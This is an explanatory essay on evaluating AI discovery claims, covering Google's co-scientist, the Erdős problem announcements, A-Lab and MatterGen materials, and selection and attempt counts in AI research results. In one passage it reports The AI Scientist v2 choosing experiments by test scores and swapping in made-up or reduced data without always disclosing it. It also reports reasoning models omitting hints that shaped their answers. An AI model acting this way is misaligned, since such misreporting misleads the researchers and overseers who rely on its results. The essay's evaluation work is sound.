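Penadés and Costa describe the test in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*. Costa had first asked the system how bacteria begin conjugation, a process in which they pass DNA directly to one another. Checking its answers would have taken months, so Penadés suggested a question they could already answer. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the group had been thinking about that question for over ten years.

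The researchers gave the system the question and a page of background that referred to two papers. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, call this background minimal. It was short, but one of the papers was the researchers' own report on cf-PICIs, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), and its title contains a large part of the answer. They had disabled tail genes in a phage and shown that a cf-PICI needs the phage's tail to form infectious particles. They had also found related cf-PICIs in distantly related bacteria. Phage biologists had known for years that the tail determines the host. Given these three findings, cf-PICIs may well use many kinds of tail.

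The next table separates what was public from what the system proposed.

| Idea | Public before the run? | In the system's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs need only tails from phages | Yes, in the 2023 paper | Yes |
| Two proteins, the adapter and the connector, join head to tail | Yes, the 2023 paper names both | Yes, as parts to study |
| The tails come from different phages | No | Yes, ranked first |
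| Heads leave the cell without tails and join them outside | No | No |
| cf-PICIs might also move by conjugation | Apparently not | Yes |

Penadés was impressed that the system pointed to the adapter and the connector, because his team had found that swapping them changes which tails a head can bind. But anyone looking for the parts that connect a head to a tail would have found both in the 2023 paper. The conjugation idea is better evidence of originality, although nobody yet knew whether it was right. Penadés and Costa had not thought of it, and neither had Eduardo Rocha, a specialist in both subjects whom they asked, so nobody who wrote the prompt could have slipped it in.

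The wording of the question may also have helped. Alqurainy and colleagues had left open two explanations for finding cf-PICIs in so many bacteria. Either the elements can enter an exceptionally broad range of hosts, or they are very old and diversified separately within each group. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) give the question as how cf-PICIs could "spread across bacterial species", which favours the first explanation. In the 2026 paper, the question is how they "exist across bacterial species", which leaves both open. The evaluator should therefore read the original prompt instead of relying on either summary.

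The researchers reply that the system could not have seen their answer, because they had kept the manuscript secret while they prepared a patent application. They also gave the same input to other AI models. None proposed swapping tails between phages, though one suggested that a single kind of tail might inject DNA into several species. This is reasonable evidence that the published pieces were not enough on their own and that the co-scientist contributed the step of combining them.

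Penadés calls the problem a perfect test because all the pieces were available. He says the system was mostly "connecting the dots", without the bias that had held his group back. He thought its reply was "crap" when they asked how the mixed particles could form. The group's bias was their assumption, held for years, that whatever leaves an infected cell already has its tail.

The group tried a second question with an unpublished answer, and the system got it wrong. Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria exchange, and the group wanted to know why they lack a short sequence that would let phages carry them around. The group's answer was that plasmids don't benefit from moving too much. Most of the literature treats them as selfish elements that spread whenever they can, and the system's hypotheses followed that view. Penadés found the hypotheses good but wrong. Two questions are a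 small sample, but they suggest that the system did well on phage tails partly because the published evidence pointed toward the correct answer.

### Erdős problems with solutions already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

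Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had also publicised the results, clarified that the model had only found solutions in the literature, and argued that this was still valuable because such papers can be very hard to find. He was right about the difficulty, since an old paper may use different terms, solve the problem in passing, or never mention Erdős. A few days earlier, Bubeck had correctly described a similar result, on problem 339, as a successful literature search.

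In this case, the outputs pointed to the papers, so the evaluator would only have needed to read one, not infer anything about training data. The mistake was to treat a database label as a dated literature search. This is a common risk with this collection, since most of Aletheia's suitable answers also turned out not to be new.

Problem 397 shows why a search by name can fail. It concerns the numbers in the middle of Pascal's triangle: 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Let M(n) be the nth of these. The question, posed in 1980, is whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal another product of them, with no number used twice. The answer is no. For every whole number a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

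M(a) × M(2a + 2) × M(c) = M(a + 1) × M(2a) × M(c + 1).

For example, a = 2 gives c = 49, so the claim is that M(2) × M(6) × M(49) equals M(3) × M(4) × M(50). The first two factors on the left multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544, and the first two on the right multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400. The left product is exactly 3.96 times the right one, and M(50) is exactly 3.96 times M(49), so the two sides are equal.

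Feng and colleagues report that Erdős problem 397 is nearly identical to a problem on a 2012 exam used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They left it out of their ratings because they considered the solution already published. Someone who searched for "Erdős problem 397" would probably have missed the exam, so the search should also use the formula and several phrasings of the question. If an older problem turns up, an expert should compare the decisive steps in the two solutions. Proofs that share an unusual substitution are more likely to be related than proofs that both use induction.

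A model's references are not a reliable guide to its sources. Feng and colleagues show a model without internet access citing a nonexistent paper on knots. A model trained to use search tools cited a real 1976 paper for a result that isn't in it. An evaluator who relied on that reference would credit the wrong source and could overlook one the model did read.

As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, a Lean certificate confirms the proof's logic but doesn't show whether the answer was already available to the system. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, ask for records of the model, its tools and every human intervention. With those records, someone can repeat the run with search turned off.

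### New materials that were old ones

In chemistry, a literature search can fail because the system describes a material differently from the literature. The best-known case is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

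In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered.

For example, a crystal with equal numbers of iron and manganese atoms can be ordered, with each element in its own fixed positions, or disordered, with the two elements sharing the same positions at random. The usual calculations repeat a small block of atoms and assign one element to each position, so they can describe only the ordered version. Even if chemists have known the disordered crystal for decades, a program that compares only ordered structures will find no match and label its prediction new.

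X-rays can often distinguish the two, because an ordered arrangement usually adds extra peaks to the scattering pattern. If those peaks are missing, the robot has probably made the old material. Leeman and colleagues found that the automated analysis was not reliable enough for such judgements, and that a trained crystallographer would consider some of its fits poor.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. This defence holds for the robots, which did choose recipes and make compounds with little help. It doesn't justify the word "novel" in the paper's title, because the people who chose an ordered representation had unintentionally made the compounds appear new.

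MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, drew similar criticism. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Claudio Zeni and colleagues used it to generate a material with a target stiffness (bulk modulus) of 200 gigapascals. The model produced TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Their partners made a sample and measured 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the target.

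Mikkel Juelsholt argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that the sample reported as TaCr₂O₆ was a disordered compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists had described that compound in 1972, and it was in MatterGen's training data. The electric charges make this identification plausible. Each oxygen has a charge of −2, while tantalum normally has +5 and chromium +3, so one tantalum and one chromium exactly balance four oxygens. TaCr₂O₆ has six oxygens, so its two chromium atoms would need to average +3.5.

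Zeni and colleagues were more careful than the A-Lab team about disorder. They reported that tantalum and chromium were disordered in the sample, and they had developed a way to match ordered structures with disordered ones when judging novelty. But the predicted compound and the 1972 compound contain the metals in different proportions, so comparing their formulas would not necessarily reveal the overlap. The evaluator should compare the literature with both the synthesized sample and the structure the model proposed.

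### Borrowed ideas in research proposals

An idea for a study is harder to check than a theorem or a crystal because it can stay the same while every sentence changes. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi tested for reworded ideas in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) by giving 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and telling them to look for similar existing work. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel AI-written proposals seemed.

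The experts found that 12 of the 50 AI-written documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the overlap. Most of the other documents resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a few seemed entirely new.

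With 50 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Telling reviewers to look for sources probably raised the count compared with a normal review, but it also makes the study useful, because a reviewer asked only "is this novel?" may not search at all. An evaluator can copy the design by giving two or three specialists a day each to find the closest earlier work and mark which steps match. Including some unlabeled human-written proposals would show how much borrowing is normal in the field.

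### Tests that keep the answer away from the system

These checks all look for a source after the system has produced the answer. A stronger approach is to make sure beforehand that the system has no access to it.

The simplest way to check whether a system already had the answer is to ask it questions newer than its training data. Feng and colleagues describe how hard it is to be sure that a question is new to a model, even a well-documented one. In January 2026, a version of Gemini Deep Think solved one problem from the 2024 olympiad completely and another with a minor mistake. Its training data ended between the 2024 and 2025 olympiads, so it might have seen the 2024 problems. It also solved the hardest 2025 problem without internet access. That problem was newer than the training data but had been public for six months, and the team did not claim that the model had never seen it.

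The recently published laws in Zhao and colleagues' tests serve the same purpose for equations. Researchers can also use unpublished problems, provided no one has entered them into a chatbot before the test, since they could then end up in training data.

Luo and colleagues invented a task designed to appear in no text on the internet. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either fits or breaks a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". Such puzzles rule out a memorised answer, but solving them is weak evidence about whether a particular scientific result was original.

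A more ambitious test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the data at 1911 and seeing whether the model can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A success would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models need. The testers would also have to avoid questions that only someone who knows relativity would think to ask.

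In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model of this kind trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier version nevertheless contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, both of which began in 1933. Later text can get into the training data when a catalogue misdates a scanned book or a new edition of an old book includes a modern introduction. Before using such a model to test a discovery, researchers should ask it about dozens of events after its cutoff date and search its training text for terms coined after that date.

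In *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), Robert Yang proposed removing one result from an existing model instead of training a new one. Researchers would remove a theorem along with everything that could reveal it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas, and consequences from which the model could work backwards. They would then ask the model to derive the theorem from its remaining knowledge. If it succeeded, that would be evidence that it had done more than recall the theorem.

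Current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After a model had apparently forgotten a set of facts, they retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining material gave no clues to those remaining facts, yet the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. A model that "rediscovers" a theorem after unlearning may have recovered it in the same way. Removing too much is also a problem, because a model that has lost much of its algebra may fail for reasons unrelated to originality.

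### If a source turns up, or none does

Finding the answer in a system's training data or search results shows that it was available, but not that the system used it. After Penadés and Costa posted their results online, for example, they asked several AI models the same question again. One found the paper with the answer but still answered incorrectly. A model may also have been trained on an answer and still work it out independently.

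Showing that the system used an available answer takes more specific evidence. A log might show that an agent opened a paper minutes before its first correct attempt. An odd step or a mistake shared by both arguments would also be evidence of use, as in the Codex dispute. If the agent had the main idea before it opened the paper, the idea didn't come from that paper, but it could still have come from the training data.

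Failing to find a source is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose an AI has just answered an "open" Erdős problem. Aletheia's results suggest that the chance a solution already exists is about nine in 13, or 69%. If a careful search would find an existing solution 80% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to 31%, still too high for a confident announcement. A second, equally good search by someone with different expertise would lower it to about 8%, provided the two searches missed different things.

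The starting probability that the answer was already published would be far lower for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians are very unlikely to have overlooked a published proof. The evaluator should search instead for pieces of the proof, such as an unusual lemma or a method from a neighbouring field, and ask how much work remained once the system had them.

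## Counting what was tried, discarded and selected

A result can be new to the literature and still be weak evidence about the system that produced it. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. A newspaper that interviews only that person will make them seem unusually good at tossing heads.

To interpret a reported success, an evaluator needs the attempt count, meaning the number of problems, runs and candidates the reported results came from. These three numbers can be very different. A company that poses 50 problems, runs its model four times on each and collects ten answers per run has produced 2,000 candidates, but it can truthfully say it "tried 50 problems".

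### How a single analysis can mislead

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured the effect of uncounted attempts in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment did nothing, with 20 people in each group. The usual statistical test should wrongly report an effect in 5% of them. They then simulated a researcher making some common choices after seeing the data, and counted how often at least one version of the analysis reported an effect.

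| What the researcher may do | False successes |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5% |
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment, in which students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to become nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song. They got this result by dropping a third song, collecting many other measures, adjusting for the age of each student's father, and setting no sample size in advance, all of which they disclosed in a second, fuller write-up in the same paper.

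Forking paths cause the same problem even when a researcher runs only one test, as Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They write a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices in the analysis. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ beforehand. Otherwise φ may depend on y, and then the usual error rate no longer holds.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher plots the results for men and women separately. The gap between treated and untreated patients looks bigger among women, so the researcher tests only the women, at the 5% significance level. The chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result.

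A team asked "How many analyses did you run?" can truthfully answer "one" and still mislead the evaluator. The evaluator should also ask what the team would have done if the first output had looked different.

### The chance of at least one false success

Suppose a check wrongly passes a false candidate with probability p, and a system submits N false candidates. The check catches each one with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, it catches them all with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one gets through is

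1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a 1% false pass rate and 200 candidates, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| False candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

To bring the risk for 200 candidates down to 5%, the check could let through only about one false candidate in 3,900.

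The probability that a particular success is false depends also on how many candidates are true, so it is not the 87%. If ten of the 200 are true and all ten pass, about two false ones will also pass, so roughly one success in six is false. If only one is true and passes, about two successes in three are false.

Whether the candidates are independent also matters. If the 200 candidates are small variations on one idea, a flaw that lets one wrongly pass the check may let all 200 pass. The average number of false passes is still two, but they occur in rare, large batches that look like strong confirmation.

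### How much a person adds by choosing

Someone who picks the right candidate from a long list has contributed to the discovery. One way to measure that contribution is in bits, each of which halves the possibilities. Picking one of 1,000 unverified hypotheses contributes at most log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one.

If the right hypothesis is one of a million equally plausible ones, a system that cuts the list to 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, and a chemist who then picks the right one supplies about 10 more. An announcement that credits the system with the hypothesis leaves out the chemist's half of the narrowing.

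A chemist who chooses one of the system's 1,000 candidates adds at most 10 bits, and one who picks at random adds none. If the system ranked the winner among its top eight, choosing it from those eight adds at most 3 bits. Google's co-scientist ranked the phage-tail hypothesis first, so nobody had to select it from further down the list. If the chemist tests all 1,000 in the laboratory and keeps the one that works, the information comes from the experiment.

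Small choices add up, even when none looks important alone. A mathematician who reads four drafts and keeps one, five times during a run, can add 2 bits each time, or 10 in total, about as much as choosing one item from a list of 1,000. Bits measure only how much a choice narrows the options. Writing the list may have taken far more or far less skill than choosing from it.

### What changes with a proof checker

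A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so p in the formula above is zero. The chance of a false success is then also zero, however many proofs the system submits. Ten checked proofs remain valid even if the company that published them hid 10,000 failures.

Hidden failures affect what readers conclude about the system. If it produced ten proofs from 20 problems, a mathematician might reasonably try it on their own conjecture, but if it produced ten from 10,000, it would probably fail. Hidden failures also affect how much credit the system should get, because staff who pick a few promising problems for it have done some of the work of a broad search.

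Selection also makes it more important to check that each formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose that 1% of 4,000 formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy, and that a system proves all of those but only 9% of the rest. It proves 40 flawed statements and about 356 sound ones, so about one success in ten comes from a slip. An evaluator should therefore compare the formal statement with the original problem for each reported success, even if the list as a whole seemed reliable.

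### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the Erdős problems partly because people tend to publicize only successes. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave it all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. They published what happened at each stage.

| Stage | Problems left | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Aletheia returned an answer as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
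| People could grade the answer | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Judged new and autonomous | 4 | 0.6% |

The count in the table drops from 63 to 13 because the other 50 proofs were valid only for interpretations of the problems that Erdős didn't intend, which often made them trivial. A proof checker given Aletheia's interpretations would have accepted all 50.

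Feng and colleagues report a success rate of 6.5%, or 13 out of the 200 graded answers. That rate is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer from Aletheia. The relevant rate is 1.9% (13 out of 700) for someone deciding whether to give Aletheia a problem, and 0.6% for someone hoping for a new result.

The table also shows that people reduced 212 answers to 13, which amounts to about 4 bits of selection for each good answer. Aletheia's own verifier sends answers back for revision until it approves one or reaches a limit, but 137 of the answers it let through were fundamentally flawed. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant fields, and they worked fast to produce a manageable list, so they may have rejected some correct answers. The experts then corrected minor inaccuracies in some solutions.

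The count of new results is an upper bound, since someone could still find an older solution. For the same run, Jiang and colleagues report five apparently new solutions and eight already in the literature, while Feng and colleagues report four and nine.

Repeated runs can also raise a score. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues entered Aletheia in First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept offline. One version solved four and another solved five, according to most of the experts who graded them. The published score of six counts the better of the two answers to each problem. The team labels it "best of 2", so readers can allow for the selection, but anyone who repeats the six without the label overstates what either version solved alone.

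### OpenAI's ten results, and then 372

OpenAI has released mathematical results both with and without a count of the problems it tried. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. The company said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

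A mathematics account on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. Nobody has confirmed this figure. If it were correct, the success rate would be 2%, and at $2,000 an attempt, each solution would have cost about $100,000, including failures.

On 29 September 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, based partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asks any company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and to say how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

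A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and this time it said how many problems it had tried. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) puts the number at approximately 4,000 research problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's advice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%.

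| What one counts | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 | 0.25% |

Leech and colleagues call a rate of 9.3% on open mathematical problems insanely impressive, though they point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A company can raise its rate by leaving hard problems off the list or lower it by adding them, so the evaluator needs the full list and the date it was finalized.

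Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the same percentage, but as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts. (Three papers had been withdrawn by then, which probably explains the difference from 722.) But 42% of the 372 problems would be only about 156, and a reader who sees just "42% verified" can't tell which total the percentage refers to.

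For the remaining results, p is not zero. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 papers needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. The formal statement of the release's theorem about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error.

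According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. This would remove most of the steering that complicates the Navier–Stokes case. But one prompt can contain a great deal, and outsiders can read only ten of the prompts. The claim would also still be true if OpenAI had run the same prompt 20 times and kept the best answer.

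The cost of a published result should include the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. There were nearly 11 attempts for each published result, so if failed attempts cost about as much, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The theorem on the zeta function is an exception, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. Results from a different procedure should have their own row and attempt count.

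Someone outside the company can also set the list of problems in advance, so that the number attempted is known. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that Bloom selected because they seemed the most difficult and interesting of those still open, and only complete Lean proofs or disproofs count as solutions. A company can't drop a problem from that list after failing to solve it, though it can still make many attempts and report only the last.

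### When the software does the selecting

In these cases people decided what to publish, but a system can also select its own results by a rule its designers wrote. Luo and colleagues tested this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a study, run it and write the paper.

Both systems had to train a program to tell which rows fit the hidden rule in the invented puzzles with coloured shapes. Such a study normally divides its examples into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Each system scores its own experiments to choose which to build on or report, and in both systems this scoring step could use the test results.

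To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order in training, validation and testing. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. Each system chose ten times per project with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones, for 200 choices in each condition.

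| System | Chose the best in training and validation: original → reversed | Chose the worst: original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

When the test scores were changed so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the highest test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment about half the time because of its test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way before and after the change.

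The harm depends on the size of the test and the number of experiments. Suppose five methods are all 70% accurate. On a test of 10,000 examples, like the one in this study, the highest-scoring of the five will land about half a percentage point above 70%. On a test of 100 examples, it will land about five points above, and the highest-scoring of 200 such methods almost 13. Selecting from five candidates on a large test is therefore a minor fault, but the same rule in a system that runs hundreds of small experiments overnight could produce an apparent discovery even if no method is better than the others.

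Luo and colleagues also found discarded data. In another experiment they deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Four of 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

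The same study compared auditing a paper alone (51% accuracy) with auditing it with the logs and code (74%). For each of four flaws, the language model examined 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so 51% is no better than guessing. For selection by test score, the model caught 32% of flawed projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while its false alarm rate went from 25% to 27%.

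That is a big improvement, but a flag alone would not prove that a paper has the flaw. If 10 papers in 100 have it, an auditor with these rates would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 90. A person would have to read the logs behind every flag. The rates may also be out of date because the study used models from 2025, and the team inserted some of the flaws by hand.

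### One accepted paper out of how many?

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist v2 and published its results in *Nature* in 2026. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the bar for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper after the review, as planned.

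The success rate for submissions was one in three. People at Sakana AI chose the three papers they thought best from those the system generated, so calculating the system's own success rate requires the total number it generated. If it had generated 30, for instance, and the other 27 would have failed, its rate would be about 3%. Choosing the best of 30 can also add almost 5 bits of information. The reviewers saw only the submitted papers, so their scores can't correct for this selection.

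### Multiverse analysis

Preregistration would have settled many of these choices in advance. Without it, an evaluator can still list the choices the team could reasonably have made, run the analysis with every combination and see how often the result holds. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel, 2016) named this a multiverse analysis and applied it to a study which had reported that women's religious and political views shift with the menstrual cycle. The data from that study's first experiment could reasonably be prepared in 120 ways, and under most of them the reported effect on religiosity was not statistically significant.

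Here is an invented example. An AI system searches hospital records and announces that a cheap vitamin shortens hospital stays. The analysis involved four choices:

- which patients to exclude (three options)
- whether to count a stay in days or in nights
- whether to adjust for how ill patients were on arrival
- whether to drop stays of more than 30 days

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. Suppose five of them are statistically significant, and all five drop the long stays. The discovery then depends on that choice, and the evaluator should find out who made it and whether they had already seen the results.

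The 24 analyses share most of their data, so five significant results out of 24 can't be read as a probability. To judge whether five is more than chance would produce, the evaluator can randomly reassign the "took the vitamin" labels among the patients, rerun all 24 analyses, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 200 of the 1,000 shuffles produce five or more significant results, the original result is unremarkable.

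Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad pointed out a weakness of multiverse analysis in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), which is that the choices may not be equally good. If adjusting for illness is clearly right, the 12 analyses without it only make the result harder to interpret, and a hostile evaluator could obscure a sound result by adding poor alternatives. Someone who hasn't seen the results should therefore list the options and justify each one.

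Finding out how much analysts differ used to take months. In a study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu ran a similar study with AI analysts, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). They gave each analyst a dataset and a fixed hypothesis, varied the language model and the persona in the prompt, and had another AI screen out runs with faulty methods. On all three datasets, the analysts often disagreed about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Changing the persona or the model shifted the answers even among runs that passed the screen.

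An evaluator can use this to run dozens of independent analyses in an afternoon. A team that wants a particular answer can do the same and publish only the analysis that gives it. The paper would look just like one from a team that had run a single analysis.

For a system that searches for proofs or materials, the evaluator can vary the prompt, the model version, the time limit and the scoring rule. Three prompts, two versions and two time limits make 12 combinations. If the system finds the result in ten of them, the team's particular set-up mattered little. If it succeeds only with the published prompt, the evaluator should read that prompt closely.

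### Records to request

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result, and strongly encourages companies to release the first outputs before anyone cleaned them up. To judge who made a discovery, an evaluator should request more than this:

- A table with one row for every problem tried, including the failures, and the number of runs on each.
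- The rule for choosing the problems, and a dated copy of the list from before the first run.
- Prompts and raw outputs for failed runs, which an interaction card leaves out, as well as for successful ones.
- Every point at which a person or a program discarded something, with the rule and the number discarded.
- Everything that people typed, edited or restarted during a run, with times.
- The total computing bill. If the logged runs account for only 60% of it, some runs are missing.

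Nobody can read millions of messages, but an evaluator can learn a lot from a random sample. If staff secretly steered 10% of the runs, an evaluator who reads the full logs of 20 randomly chosen runs has an 88% chance of finding at least one that was steered. The evaluator must choose the runs, because letting the company choose them would introduce another round of selection.

A log is a record that software makes automatically as events happen. OpenAI published compressed summaries of the model's attempts, rather than logs, for the ten results that have prompts. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces". The person or program that summarizes a three-hour run in two pages will probably keep the idea that worked, but may well leave out the paper that the model opened just before it had the idea. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning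 to check that it had not simply copied the four solutions it rediscovered.

Even the model's complete reasoning is not enough to establish what was tried and discarded. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning also can't include events outside the model. If an employee stopped nine runs and let the tenth continue, the tenth run's reasoning would contain no sign of the other nine.

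Teams can't easily recreate these records afterwards. OpenAI also entered First Proof in February 2026, and Feng and colleagues note that it admitted to human guidance without disclosing the details. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes that effort as a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules. Experts accepted five of the six solutions that OpenAI had called highly likely to be correct, but determining how much the staff contributed to them would require a record made during the sprint.

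## Removing one input at a time

A complete record of a run can show that someone gave the system a hint, but not whether the system needed it. To find out, an evaluator can remove one input, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how much less often the system succeeds. This is called an ablation, and the comparison of hydrotope runs with and without the true hint was one example. A baseline comparison replaces the system, or one of its parts, with a simpler method.

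### What to replace, and with what

Four replacements cover most discovery claims:

- A neutral prompt for the expert's prompt. The neutral one states the problem, the permitted tools and the form of the answer, but nothing about the method. Someone who doesn't know the answer should write it, because an expert who tries to leave out the hints may still keep a telling phrase.
- A simpler search for the model. This could be random guessing, a standard optimisation routine or an older language model, with the same scoring function and the same number of attempts. If it also finds the result, the people who set up the problem had probably made it easy, which is also the reason for drawing random concepts from AM's search space.
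- A different operator. Another person gets the same prompt and the same written instructions, but decides for themselves when to step in. If only the original operator succeeds, that person's judgement during the run probably mattered.
- A fresh run by outsiders. They follow the published description without asking the developers for help. This removes every undisclosed input at once, so a failure doesn't identify the missing one.

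Changing the model is easiest when the problems and the checking programs are public. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) released 113 mostly unsolved problems with their checking programs in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, so anyone can run two models on the same task.

Some inputs can be replaced but not removed. A search needs a score, for instance, so an evaluator who suspects the scoring function has to ask someone else to write another one. The representation also has to be replaced, as in a re-encoding test.

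### An invented example

Suppose a language model has found a formula after an expert wrote its prompt. An evaluator tries four set-ups, 20 times each. The simpler method is a random search, which can't read a prompt, so the evaluator turns the expert's hints into limits on the formulas it may draw. These are the invented numbers of successes out of 20:

| | Expert prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
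| Language model | 18 | 6 |
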